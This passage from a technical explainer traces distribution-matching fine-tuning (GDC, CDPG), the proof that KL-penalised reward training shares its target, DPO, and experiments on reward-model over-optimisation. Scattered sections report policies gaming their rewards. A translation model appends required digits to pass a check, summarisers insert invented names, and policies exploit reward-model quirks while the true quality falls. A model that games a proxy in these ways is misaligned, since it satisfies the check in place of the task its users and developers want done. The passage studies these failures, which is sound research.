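2. The program samples texts from q and computes the weight P(x)/q(x) of each.
3. It raises the log probability of each text under the policy in proportion to its weight.
4. It estimates KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q) from the same samples. If the policy is closer to the target, it becomes the new proposal.

The comparison in the last step requires Z, which is the average of P(x)/q(x) over texts sampled from q. The program keeps a running estimate of Z and refines it with every sample drawn during training.

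Parshakova and colleagues first tested DPG on small recurrent networks, using strings of 30 random bits that all contained a fixed pattern. With only 500 training strings, the networks trained with DPG generated the pattern about 280 times as often, on average, as networks trained in the ordinary way. The setting was simple enough that the researchers could also sample from the energy-based model directly, and DPG closely matched the results of supervised training on those samples.

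### Why rare constraints are hard

When training starts, the proposal is the base model. For a filter, each sampled text then has a weight of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the share that passes is Z. GPT-2 uses the word "Vampire" in about nine texts in 100,000. A batch of 2,048 texts would contain 0.18 such texts on average, and about five batches in six would contain none. The standard deviation of the weights is 105 times their mean, compared with 1.5 times in the three-answer example.

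Replacing the proposal with a better one produces more examples. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with words at three levels of rarity. The adaptive versions converged much faster than one with a fixed proposal, and the advantage was larger for rarer words.

Even with a better proposal, the weights still vary, because P(x)/q(x) is a ratio of probabilities for whole texts and small differences at each token multiply. If the base model gives every token of an acceptable 40-token text a probability 1.2 times as high as the proposal does, the text's weight is about 1,500. A few such texts can dominate an update. Korbak and colleagues later confirmed that DPG has the same noisy gradients as REINFORCE and reduced the noise by adding a baseline.

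### GPT-2 with pointwise constraints

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, using 17 pointwise constraints. Nine required a particular word, ranging in frequency from "US", which appeared in 0.7% of GPT-2's texts, to "amusing", which appeared in 0.006%. Four required a word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to label the text as, for example, very positive or clickbait. The texts were 25 or 40 tokens long.

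"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" compared GDC with three kinds of reward training: REINFORCE with the filter as its reward, REINFORCE with P(x) as its reward, and the PPO method of Ziegler and colleagues, with its KL penalty. Averaged over the 17 tasks, GDC was the most stable and came closest to the target distribution. It also had the best diversity scores overall.

The samples for the "very positive" constraint show how the methods failed. Plain REINFORCE degenerated into strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". These strings differed from one another, so the repetition was mostly within each sample. REINFORCE on P(x) produced the same fluent sentence in all 10,000 samples, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

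Ziegler's method produced that same sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another sentence 3,560 times, together 80% of its output. P(x) is largest for the acceptable text that is most likely under the base model, so the shared sentence was probably one that was already likely under GPT-2. A policy can repeat such a sentence with a relatively small KL penalty. This severe loss of variety occurred in 5 of the 17 tasks, although the penalised policy met the constraints slightly more often on average than GDC did.

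The comparison was somewhat uneven. GDC trained on 2,048 texts per update, and the other methods on 256. The researchers also set a target divergence of 6 nats for Ziegler's method, but for seven of the nine words, a policy that always uses the word must be more than 6 nats from GPT-2. For "amusing", the minimum is 9.7 nats. Different settings might have produced a less repetitive policy, so the experiment is better evidence about the two unpenalised baselines than about KL penalties in general.

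When training stopped, GDC's policies still produced some texts that broke the constraint. To test whether DPG was the cause, Khalifa and colleagues tried plain supervised training. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2 over about 48 hours, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained on all but 500, which they held out for validation. The model that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its own texts, and higher rates came with overfitting.

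The researchers took this as a hint that such constraints are hard to impose without moving far from the base model. But the target distribution meets the constraint perfectly while staying as close to the base model as possible, so the difficulty must lie in the network or the training. With so few examples, it is hard to tell which.

### Biographies with a required balance

To test distributional constraints, Khalifa and colleagues first trained the small GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Women are the subject of about 18.6% of the biographies on English Wikipedia, but only 7.4% of those the model generated. They counted pronouns to identify gender and searched for words from a list to identify professions. They then ran six experiments, four of which combined a gender balance with a single required profession.

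| Experiment | Feature | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports and gender | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Art and gender | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
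| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Business and gender | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science and gender | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Some of these figures differ slightly elsewhere in the paper, which also gives 35.6% for women in the first experiment.

Every feature moved in the required direction, and the share of business biographies stayed near 10% while the others changed. But the share of women never exceeded 38%, and science, the rarest profession, fell furthest short of its target. Khalifa and colleagues were too generous in writing that the mixed constraints rose by "just the right amount".

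The tolerance in fitting λ may explain much of the shortfall in the first experiment, since a target of 40% women would have passed the test. It can't explain the result for science in the second experiment, which finished 20 points below its requirement, because an error of that size would have failed the test by a factor of four. The policy must have stopped well short of its target there. Neither experiment included a reward-trained model, so they show that GDC can shift the balance of a model's output but not how it compares with other methods.

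### Code that compiles

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) applied the method to Python in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 713,000 short functions. About 56% of the functions it generated compiled, so Z was 0.56 and the target was only 0.58 nats from the base model.

REINFORCE raised the compile rate quickly by writing mostly one-line functions, which offer few opportunities for error. These short functions also improved Self-BLEU and distinct-1, which wrongly suggested more variety. REINFORCE on P(x) reached a perfect compile rate by repeating a single function. KL-adaptive DPG was the only method that steadily raised the compile rate while moving closer to the target. Its functions were only slightly shorter and simpler than the base model's, though some still did not compile.

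### A separate target for every prompt

So far the models wrote without prompts during training, while most uses of language models begin with one. A prompt c changes the target:

P_c(x) = a(x|c) b(x, c)

The total, Z_c, also varies from prompt to prompt, so DPG can no longer treat it as part of the step size. If half of the base model's answers to one prompt are acceptable but only one in 200 to another, the first prompt has 100 times as much total weight in the update, and training would mostly reflect the prompts that were already easy.

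Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) corrected this in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* with conditional DPG (CDPG). For each prompt, CDPG samples several texts from the policy, estimates Z_c as the average of P_c(x)/π(x|c), and divides each weight by that estimate. Every prompt then counts equally on average, and training minimises the policy's forward KL from each prompt's target, averaged over prompts.

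One test required the small translation model T5-small to write "2" instead of "deux" when translating "two" into French. Its compliance rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. When trained with REINFORCE, the model learned to append all the required digits to the end of each translation, which passed the check but ruined the translations. Ziegler's method kept the model so close to the base model that compliance barely improved.

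In another test, summaries had to name at least four people, places or other entities, all of them present in the source. CDPG's summaries named more entities, named them more accurately, and overlapped more with human-written summaries. REINFORCE added many irrelevant or invented names. A version of CDPG without the correction for Z_c did clearly worse, though the gap was smaller in code generation, where Z_c varied less between prompts.

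For code, the researchers gave a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model the first line of each function. CDPG raised the compile rate from about 40% to about 65%. Ziegler's method, which had hardly changed the model in the other two tasks, produced simple and very repetitive functions.

CDPG used only yes-or-no filters, and Korbak and colleagues left distributional constraints with prompts to future work. The method could therefore make a model follow a prompt or balance its outputs as a whole, but not both. All of these language experiments used fairly short texts and models of roughly 100 million parameters, whereas InstructGPT, in 2022, had up to 175 billion. Tests of distributional control on large models came later.

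## The two methods are shown to share a target, 2022 to 2023

A developer who uses distribution matching writes down a target distribution before training starts. A developer who maximises reward with a KL penalty chooses only a reward and a β, but those two choices also determine a target, whether or not anyone works it out:

p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ a(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The formula for the target distribution multiplies each text's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak and colleagues proved in 2022 that maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the policy's reverse KL from this target.

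### The proof

The proof starts from the reverse KL divergence, with x drawn from π:

KL(π‖p) = E[log π(x) − log p(x)]

The logarithm of the target is log a(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Putting this in gives

KL(π‖p) = E[log(π(x)/a(x))] − E[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first term on the right is KL(π‖a), the divergence from the base model. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p)

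The left-hand side is the penalised objective. On the right, β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective can rise only if the policy's reverse KL from the target falls. If the policy could be any distribution, the best choice would be p, where the divergence is zero and the objective equals β log Z. A real network may be unable to represent p exactly, but the equation holds for every policy. The two objectives therefore rank all the policies the network can represent in the same order, and their gradients lead to the same parameter changes.

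In the three-answer example, the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B and C. The target depends on β as follows.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.484 | 0.054 | 0.538 | 0.122 | 0.416 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.9999 | 1.203 | 0.880 |

With β at 1, a correct answer's weight is multiplied by only e, about 2.72, and the target gives the wrong answer 46% of the time. The two-answer policy, which is never wrong, scores −0.204 on this objective, below the base model's 0.30. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the target gives the wrong answer about once in 9,400 attempts. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches the two-answer policy, which is also GDC's target for a right-or-wrong filter. At exactly zero, the penalty disappears and that policy scores the same as any other mixture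 of B and C.

B and C have equal rewards, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and their ratio stays at nine to one for every β. When rewards differ, even a small gap can change the ratio greatly. With β at 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies a text's odds relative to another by about 148. Later work found that the target itself often concentrates on a few answers.

The formula also gives β an exact meaning. If one text's reward exceeds another's by β, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e. Korbak and colleagues complained that β lacks a clear meaning, and they were partly right, because a developer rarely knows what mixture of texts a given β will produce. Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts β during training, so it also shifts the target.

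### Which targets a reward can express

GDC's exponential target has the same form when the reward is its only feature and 1/β is that feature's weight. For the biographies, GDC needed a weight of 2.53 to bring the share of women to one half. Giving each biography of a woman a reward of 1 and setting β to 1/2.53, or about 0.40, produces the same target.

This qualifies a claim about generality. Korbak and colleagues describe the target of penalised training as restrictive in form, and Korbak calls distribution matching strictly more general. But a developer who already has a target p can always set the reward to

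r(x) = β log[p(x)/a(x)]

and the penalised objective will then have p as its target. The only conditions are that p gives no probability to texts the base model could never produce, and that the reward is minus infinity wherever p is zero. Distribution matching is more general in that it lets a developer state the target directly, in terms such as "half of the biographies", and choose which divergence to minimise. It doesn't offer a larger set of targets.

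### The gradients side by side

The two families also have similar training steps. Each samples texts from the policy, gives each text a weight, and averages the weight times ∇log π(x). Here P(x) is the target before division by Z.

| | Reward only | Reward with KL penalty | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a text | r(x) | r(x) − β log[π(x)/a(x)] | P(x)/π(x) |
| Average weight under the policy | Changes with the policy | Changes with the policy | Z for every policy |
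| Weight when the policy equals the target | r(x) | β log Z for every text | Z for every text |

The weights in the last two columns contain π(x), so they change as the policy changes. When a reward depends on the policy, the gradient of its average has two parts:

∇E[R(x)] = E[∇R(x)] + E[R(x) ∇log π(x)]

REINFORCE computes only the second part, which is enough for the penalised reward because the first part averages to zero.

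For DPG the first part isn't zero. The gradient of P(x)/π(x) is −(P(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x), the negative of the quantity in the second part, so the two parts cancel and the whole gradient is zero. This happens because the average of P(x)/π(x) is Σ P(x), or Z, for any policy that can produce all the wanted texts, as the last table shows, so training can't raise it. DPG's update has the form of a reward gradient with P(x)/π(x) as the reward, but it reduces forward KL from the target rather than maximising that reward.

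The difference matters most when the policy has almost stopped producing an answer. In this example, the target uses β = 1, each answer has one adjustable score as before, and the probability that the policy doesn't give to C is split about evenly between A and B. When C's probability is one in a hundred, the expected upward push on its score is 0.017 under the penalised objective and 0.066 under DPG. When C's probability is one in a million, the push is 0.00001 under the penalised objective and 0.08 under DPG. DPG's weight grows in proportion to C's rarity, while the penalised weight grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, too slowly to make up for how seldom the policy produces C. But DPG's push then comes from a single sample in a million, with a weight of about 80,000, so a practical run would probably never see it.

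### A baseline for DPG

That noise was the practical problem that Korbak and colleagues set out to reduce. They borrowed the baseline that developers already subtract from rewards in REINFORCE. For DPG the average weight is Z, so each text's weight becomes P(x)/π(x) − Z. When the samples come from a separate proposal q, the weight becomes

P(x)/q(x) − Z π(x)/q(x)

As in REINFORCE, the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Z also stays constant throughout training, so every sample in the run can contribute to its estimate, whereas an average reward must be re-estimated whenever the policy changes.

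When the three-answer example uses a right-or-wrong filter and samples from the base model, A, B and C have weights of 0, 1 and 1 without the baseline, so a sample of A adds nothing to the update. The baseline changes the weights to −0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, so a sample of A now lowers A's probability.

The baseline's benefit is clearest once the policy has reached the target. Without the baseline, every text the policy produces has a weight of 0.3, so a batch that happens to contain too many Bs raises B's probability even though it is already correct. With the baseline, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

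### Ten tasks with GPT-2

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with the smallest GPT-2, comparing ordinary GDC with GDC++, a version that subtracts the baseline. Six tasks had pointwise constraints: the word "amazing", the word "WikiLeaks", a word from a politics or a science list, and positive or negative sentiment. The other four used the model trained on biographies. One required 50% of the biographies to be about women, one required 25% to be from each of four topics, and two combined a gender balance with a required topic.

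The researchers also ran REINFORCE and Ziegler's KL-penalised method on the six pointwise tasks. The table shows averages of their final figures. The forward KL column leaves out "WikiLeaks" because the paper lists a divergence of zero for Ziegler's method on that task, which can't be right for a policy that omitted the word from 32% of its texts.

| Method | Constraint met | Forward KL from target, KL(p‖π) | KL from GPT-2, KL(π‖a) | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 |
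|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untuned | 7% | 3.1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 156 | 79.6 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Ziegler's method | 91% | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GDC | 60% | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GDC++ | 60% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

REINFORCE met every constraint, but its output degenerated into heavy repetition, both within texts and across them. Ziegler's method kept individual texts as varied as GPT-2's, but its texts resembled one another more than GPT-2's did. GDC and GDC++ stayed closer to the target and to GPT-2 and lost less variety, but they met the constraint much less often. Ziegler's method met it more often than GDC++ in five of the six tasks.

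Part of the extra drift under Ziegler's method came from its settings. The researchers set the controller to a divergence of 6 nats, so it lowered β whenever the policy was closer to GPT-2 than that. For the word lists and the sentiments, the target distribution was only 2.1 to 2.8 nats from GPT-2, so the controller kept weakening the penalty after the policy had moved far enough. On the science list, the policy met the constraint in practically every text, but it was 5.9 nats from GPT-2, while the target was 2.8 nats away. By the Pythagorean identity, the policy was about 3 nats from the target, and all of that distance came from reweighting acceptable texts.

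Korbak and colleagues also found that training with Ziegler's method was very unstable, with large fluctuations. They didn't isolate a cause, but the method keeps changing β, which also changes the target, and this may have contributed.

The baseline helped, though less uniformly than Korbak and colleagues claim. GDC++ ended closer to the original model than GDC in all ten tasks and met the constraints better in seven. They write that it also came closer to the target in all ten, but their figures show this in only nine. The exception was the task that combined sports with a gender balance, where forward KL from the target rose from 0.24 to 0.87. They reported no error bars, though they said results hardly varied between random seeds.

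The baseline helped most clearly with small batches. In the "amazing" task, GDC++ needed about 1 million sampled texts to reach the point where half its outputs contained the word when it trained on 256 texts per update, and 4 million when it trained on 2,048, though the smaller batches took about twice as many updates. GDC, which lacks the baseline, never reached one half with batches of 256.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

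In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues interpret the shared target as the result of updating a belief. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the distribution held before seeing the evidence, multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the evidence, and normalises the result to get the posterior. In their account, the base model a(x) is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior.

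The three-answer example can make this concrete. Suppose a judge always accepts B and C, and accepts A with probability exp(−1/β). With β at 1, that probability is 0.37. If the base model writes an answer and the judge accepts it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer was A:

(0.70 × 0.37) / (0.70 × 0.37 + 0.30) = 0.46

This is the target's probability for A. When β is small, the reward counts as strong evidence. With β at 0.1, for example, the judge would accept A only about once in 22,000 times, and acceptance would be much stronger evidence that the answer was correct.

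This evidence is assumed, however, not supplied by an actual judge. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the assumption that the policy is optimal for the reward, and Korbak later reworded this to say that the policy optimally trades off the reward against the prior. Exponentiating a reward to turn it into evidence is a modelling choice, and the Bayesian argument doesn't establish that people's preferences have this form.

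On this reading, training with a KL penalty is variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is too complicated to use directly. It searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL from the posterior. Here the family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

Korbak and colleagues mainly emphasise that this separates choosing a target, which they call modelling, from approximating it, which they call inference. For example, if a chatbot must never curse but may otherwise speak normally, a developer can choose the target a(x)b(x)/Z, where b(x) is 0 for a text that contains a curse and 1 for any other. (The paper mistakenly swaps these two values, and Korbak's thesis repeats the error.) The developer can then fine-tune the model to approximate the target, or leave the model unchanged and generate texts until one contains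 no curse.

Separating the target from the training that approximates it helps to diagnose failures. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Ziegler's method produced one sentence about journalism in 44% of its samples. If the reward only records whether a text passes a filter, the target keeps all passing texts in the base model's proportions, whatever the value of β. GPT-2 writes that sentence in far fewer than 44% of its passing texts, so training had failed to approximate the target. When Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy whole sentences, however, the labellers had rewarded copying, so the target itself favoured copies and a better approximation would have produced more of them.

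### Should a model choose or sample?

The Bayesian argument assumes that a language model should be a distribution over many texts. Without that assumption, it is less clear that collapsing onto one excellent answer is a fault. A maze-solving program should give the shortest path every time, and spreading its answers over the ten shortest paths would make it worse. A weather model should give a distribution, because nobody can know tomorrow's weather and people want the probabilities.

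Many language model tasks are more like the maze. When a model searches the web, runs code or negotiates with someone, it seems best for it to take the action that looks best at each step. On this view, the KL penalty is useful mainly during training, when it keeps the policy trying different things and slows its movement enough for people to update the reward model.

Someone who wants variety can also reward it directly, for example by asking for a solution that differs from all earlier attempts. The resulting distribution may not resemble the base model's. Suppose a user samples ten answers and wants to see both correct ones, B and C. The two-answer policy, which keeps the base model's ratio of nine to one, produces both 65% of the time. A policy that gives each answer half the time produces both 99.8% of the time. The base model's ratio is a poor guide here because it reflects only how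 often each answer appeared in the training data.

The case for staying close to the base model is strongest when the reward is unreliable. Human text already contains a great deal of knowledge, reasoning and ordinary values. A reward model used to adjust that distribution only has to be accurate for texts fairly like those people write, which is easier than judging every possible string. Someone who doubts that people can ever reward what is true rather than what sounds true has reason to always give the base model some weight. If the goal is a system that predicts text or answers questions from human knowledge, conditioning the base model's distribution on feedback is close to the goal itself.

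The disagreement is therefore partly about what the model is for and partly about how good rewards can become. Korbak and colleagues are right that plain reward maximisation doesn't encourage variety, but they don't show that the base model's variety suits every use.

### Does matching a distribution explain the success?

Korbak and colleagues go further and claim that KL-penalised training works because it minimises a divergence. They call their argument a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without the divergence leads to degeneration, while GDC minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning and works well. They conclude that reinforcement learning isn't an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models.

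The first half holds for the experiments they cite, but reward training without a penalty doesn't always fail. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a training run of OLMo-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with no KL penalty (β = 0). The reward, which came from an automatic check, climbed steadily over about a million attempts, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. The lecture calls this pattern healthy, though the curves can't show whether the model's answers became less varied.

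Developers may still keep the model close to its prior in such runs by clipping the updates or stopping early, and a defender could cite this in reply. But by that standard, almost any successful fine-tuning would count as minimising a divergence, even where nobody can name the target.

The second half is based on GDC, which had worked on small models and short texts. In the ten-task experiment, it met pointwise constraints only 60% of the time, and whether that is good enough depends on how much the constraint matters.

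The proof also makes the claim hard to test, because maximising the penalised reward and minimising reverse KL from the target are the same objective. No experiment on that objective alone can provide evidence for one description over the other. A test would have to alter the objective, for example by changing the direction of the divergence, the size of the penalty or the reward.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their account. It doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model in experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022). It also gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β, and it takes the reward as given, although reward models are imperfect and labellers often disagree.

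### Direct preference optimisation

The shared target soon led to a new training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x) = β log[p(x)/a(x)] + β log Z

This is hard to use directly, because nobody can calculate Z for a real model. But people who compare two texts reveal only the difference between their rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons from 1952, makes the probability that a person prefers text w to text l

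σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Both texts answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy π in place of the target p and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison in which a person preferred w to l, DPO reduces the loss

−log σ(β log[π(w)/a(w)] − β log[π(l)/a(l)])

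In the three-answer example with β at 1, suppose people prefer B to A 73% of the time and are indifferent between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means B's reward is 1 higher than A's and equal to C's. With enough comparisons, the policy with the lowest loss is the target from the first table, with probabilities of 0.462 for A, 0.484 for B and 0.054 for C. Its log ratio to the base model is 0.584 for B and −0.416 for A, a difference of exactly 1.

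Each training step makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. The quantity β log[π(x)/a(x)] acts as an estimate of the reward, and each step is scaled by a factor that is larger when the estimate is higher for the rejected text. At the start, the policy equals the base model, so the factor is one half for every pair. It shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to rank a pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this factor.

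DPO thus keeps the target of KL-penalised training but changes how the policy is trained towards it. The developer collects the comparisons beforehand and doesn't need to sample from the policy during training. But the loss covers only the texts in the data, and for each pair it depends only on the difference between the two texts' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. The loss can therefore fall even if both texts become less likely, as long as the rejected text's probability falls by a larger factor. The loss doesn't specify which other texts gain the lost probability.

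The first experiment tested this change in isolation. Rafailov and colleagues tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared methods across 22 training runs with different settings. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence from the starting model, even against PPO runs that used the classifier's score as their reward. The two methods share an objective, so PPO's lower reward at the same divergence suggests that it approximated the solution poorly.

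When a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time after DPO training and 57% after PPO training. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence about PPO, because the only PPO-trained model the researchers tested there did no better than an untuned one. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO performed about as well.

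The scores of 61% and 57% came from sampling at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. That was the best setting for the PPO model, whose summaries became much worse at high temperatures, while DPO's held up better. For the human comparison, the researchers sampled DPO's summaries at a temperature of 0.25, which still strongly favours likely tokens. Sampling at low temperatures favours a narrow range of outputs over the model's full distribution, which suits a task that needs one good summary and doesn't reward variety.

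Rafailov and colleagues noticed that DPO's dialogue scores fell slightly late in training and asked whether this was over-optimisation. Later experiments addressed the question.

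## Over-optimisation of a flawed reward is measured, 2022 to 2026

A training method can reach its target exactly and still make a model's text worse if the reward that defines the target is a flawed proxy. Stiennon and colleagues saw signs of this in 2020. They trained summarisation policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, each with a different β, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

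Their samples from a policy about 250 nats from the base model show both degeneration and partial collapse. Nearly every summary followed one template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise" and a closing "pls halp", though most still conveyed the gist of the post.

Tests of the reward models found flaws that such a policy could exploit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the shorter version higher about 63 to 66% of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. In about 42% of cases, the same model scored a post's title higher when it appeared twice than when it appeared once.

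### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the gold reward throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

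They then optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. The gold reward typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. All scores are shifted so that the base model averages 0, and the gold scores have a variance of 1.

The experiment included the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is sometimes wrong too. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work, which measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not between the labels and what people want.

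### Best-of-n sampling and its KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no parameters, but the answers it keeps still follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the base model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

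| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 1.000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Drawing sixty times as many answers adds only about 4 nats.

Several papers, including those of Stiennon and Gao and their colleagues, treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no answer comes up twice and that no two answers tie. In the three-answer example, the best of 1,000 answers according to the exact checker is practically always correct, and random choice among the ties keeps B and C at nine to one. The result is the two-answer policy, which is 1.20 nats from the base model, while the formula gives 5.91. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely,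 which is usually true of long answers but often not of one-word answers. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the base model, and looked for curves that fitted. They found a different one for each method:

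best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − γ log d)

The coefficients α and γ differ between the two laws and depend on the proxy. (The paper writes γ as β, which is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2γd for best-of-n and α − γ log d − γ for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
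| Value of d at the peak | α/(2γ) | exp(α/γ − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4γ) | γ exp(α/γ − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2γ) as the maximum gold score under best-of-n, but that expression is the point at which the score peaks.

Invented coefficients can illustrate the curves. With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.12, best-of-n reaches its maximum gold reward of 0.75 at a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.1, reinforcement learning peaks at almost the same reward, 0.74, but at a KL of 55 nats.

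Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold near the start of training.

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the first version, the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, so selecting high scores partly selects for positive noise. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as the gold score, a proxy gain of 2 brings a gold gain of only 1 on average. The gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score, and the researchers connect this shortfall with α. In the second version, the reward model learns a rule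 that fails outside its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model may reward length without limit. This can make the gold reward fall, and the researchers connect it mostly with γ.

Larger proxies caused less over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across proxy sizes, while γ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, a reward model hardly did better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A model trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686 on held-out comparisons, where random guessing has a loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

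The larger, 6-billion-parameter policy started better and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't exploit the proxy more than the smaller policy did. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

### What the KL penalty changed

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with penalties of several sizes. At a given KL from the base model, penalised and unpenalised policies had about the same gold reward. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

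The penalty raised the proxy reward that a policy earned at a given KL from the base model. This agrees with the mathematics of the shared target, which has the highest average proxy reward of any distribution at the same KL. But that result doesn't cover the gold reward, which did not measurably increase here, so the gap between the two rewards was wider with the penalty.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits each update, which slowed the policy's movement. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they couldn't explain why. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty need not improve the trade-off between drift and quality, but it doesn't rule out that some penalty could.

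The experiments also showed that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the base model already writes, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each step from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. Charts of reward against KL, such as the one that favoured DPO over PPO on film reviews, show how much reward each method obtains at a given KL, but not whether the methods have optimised the proxy equally.

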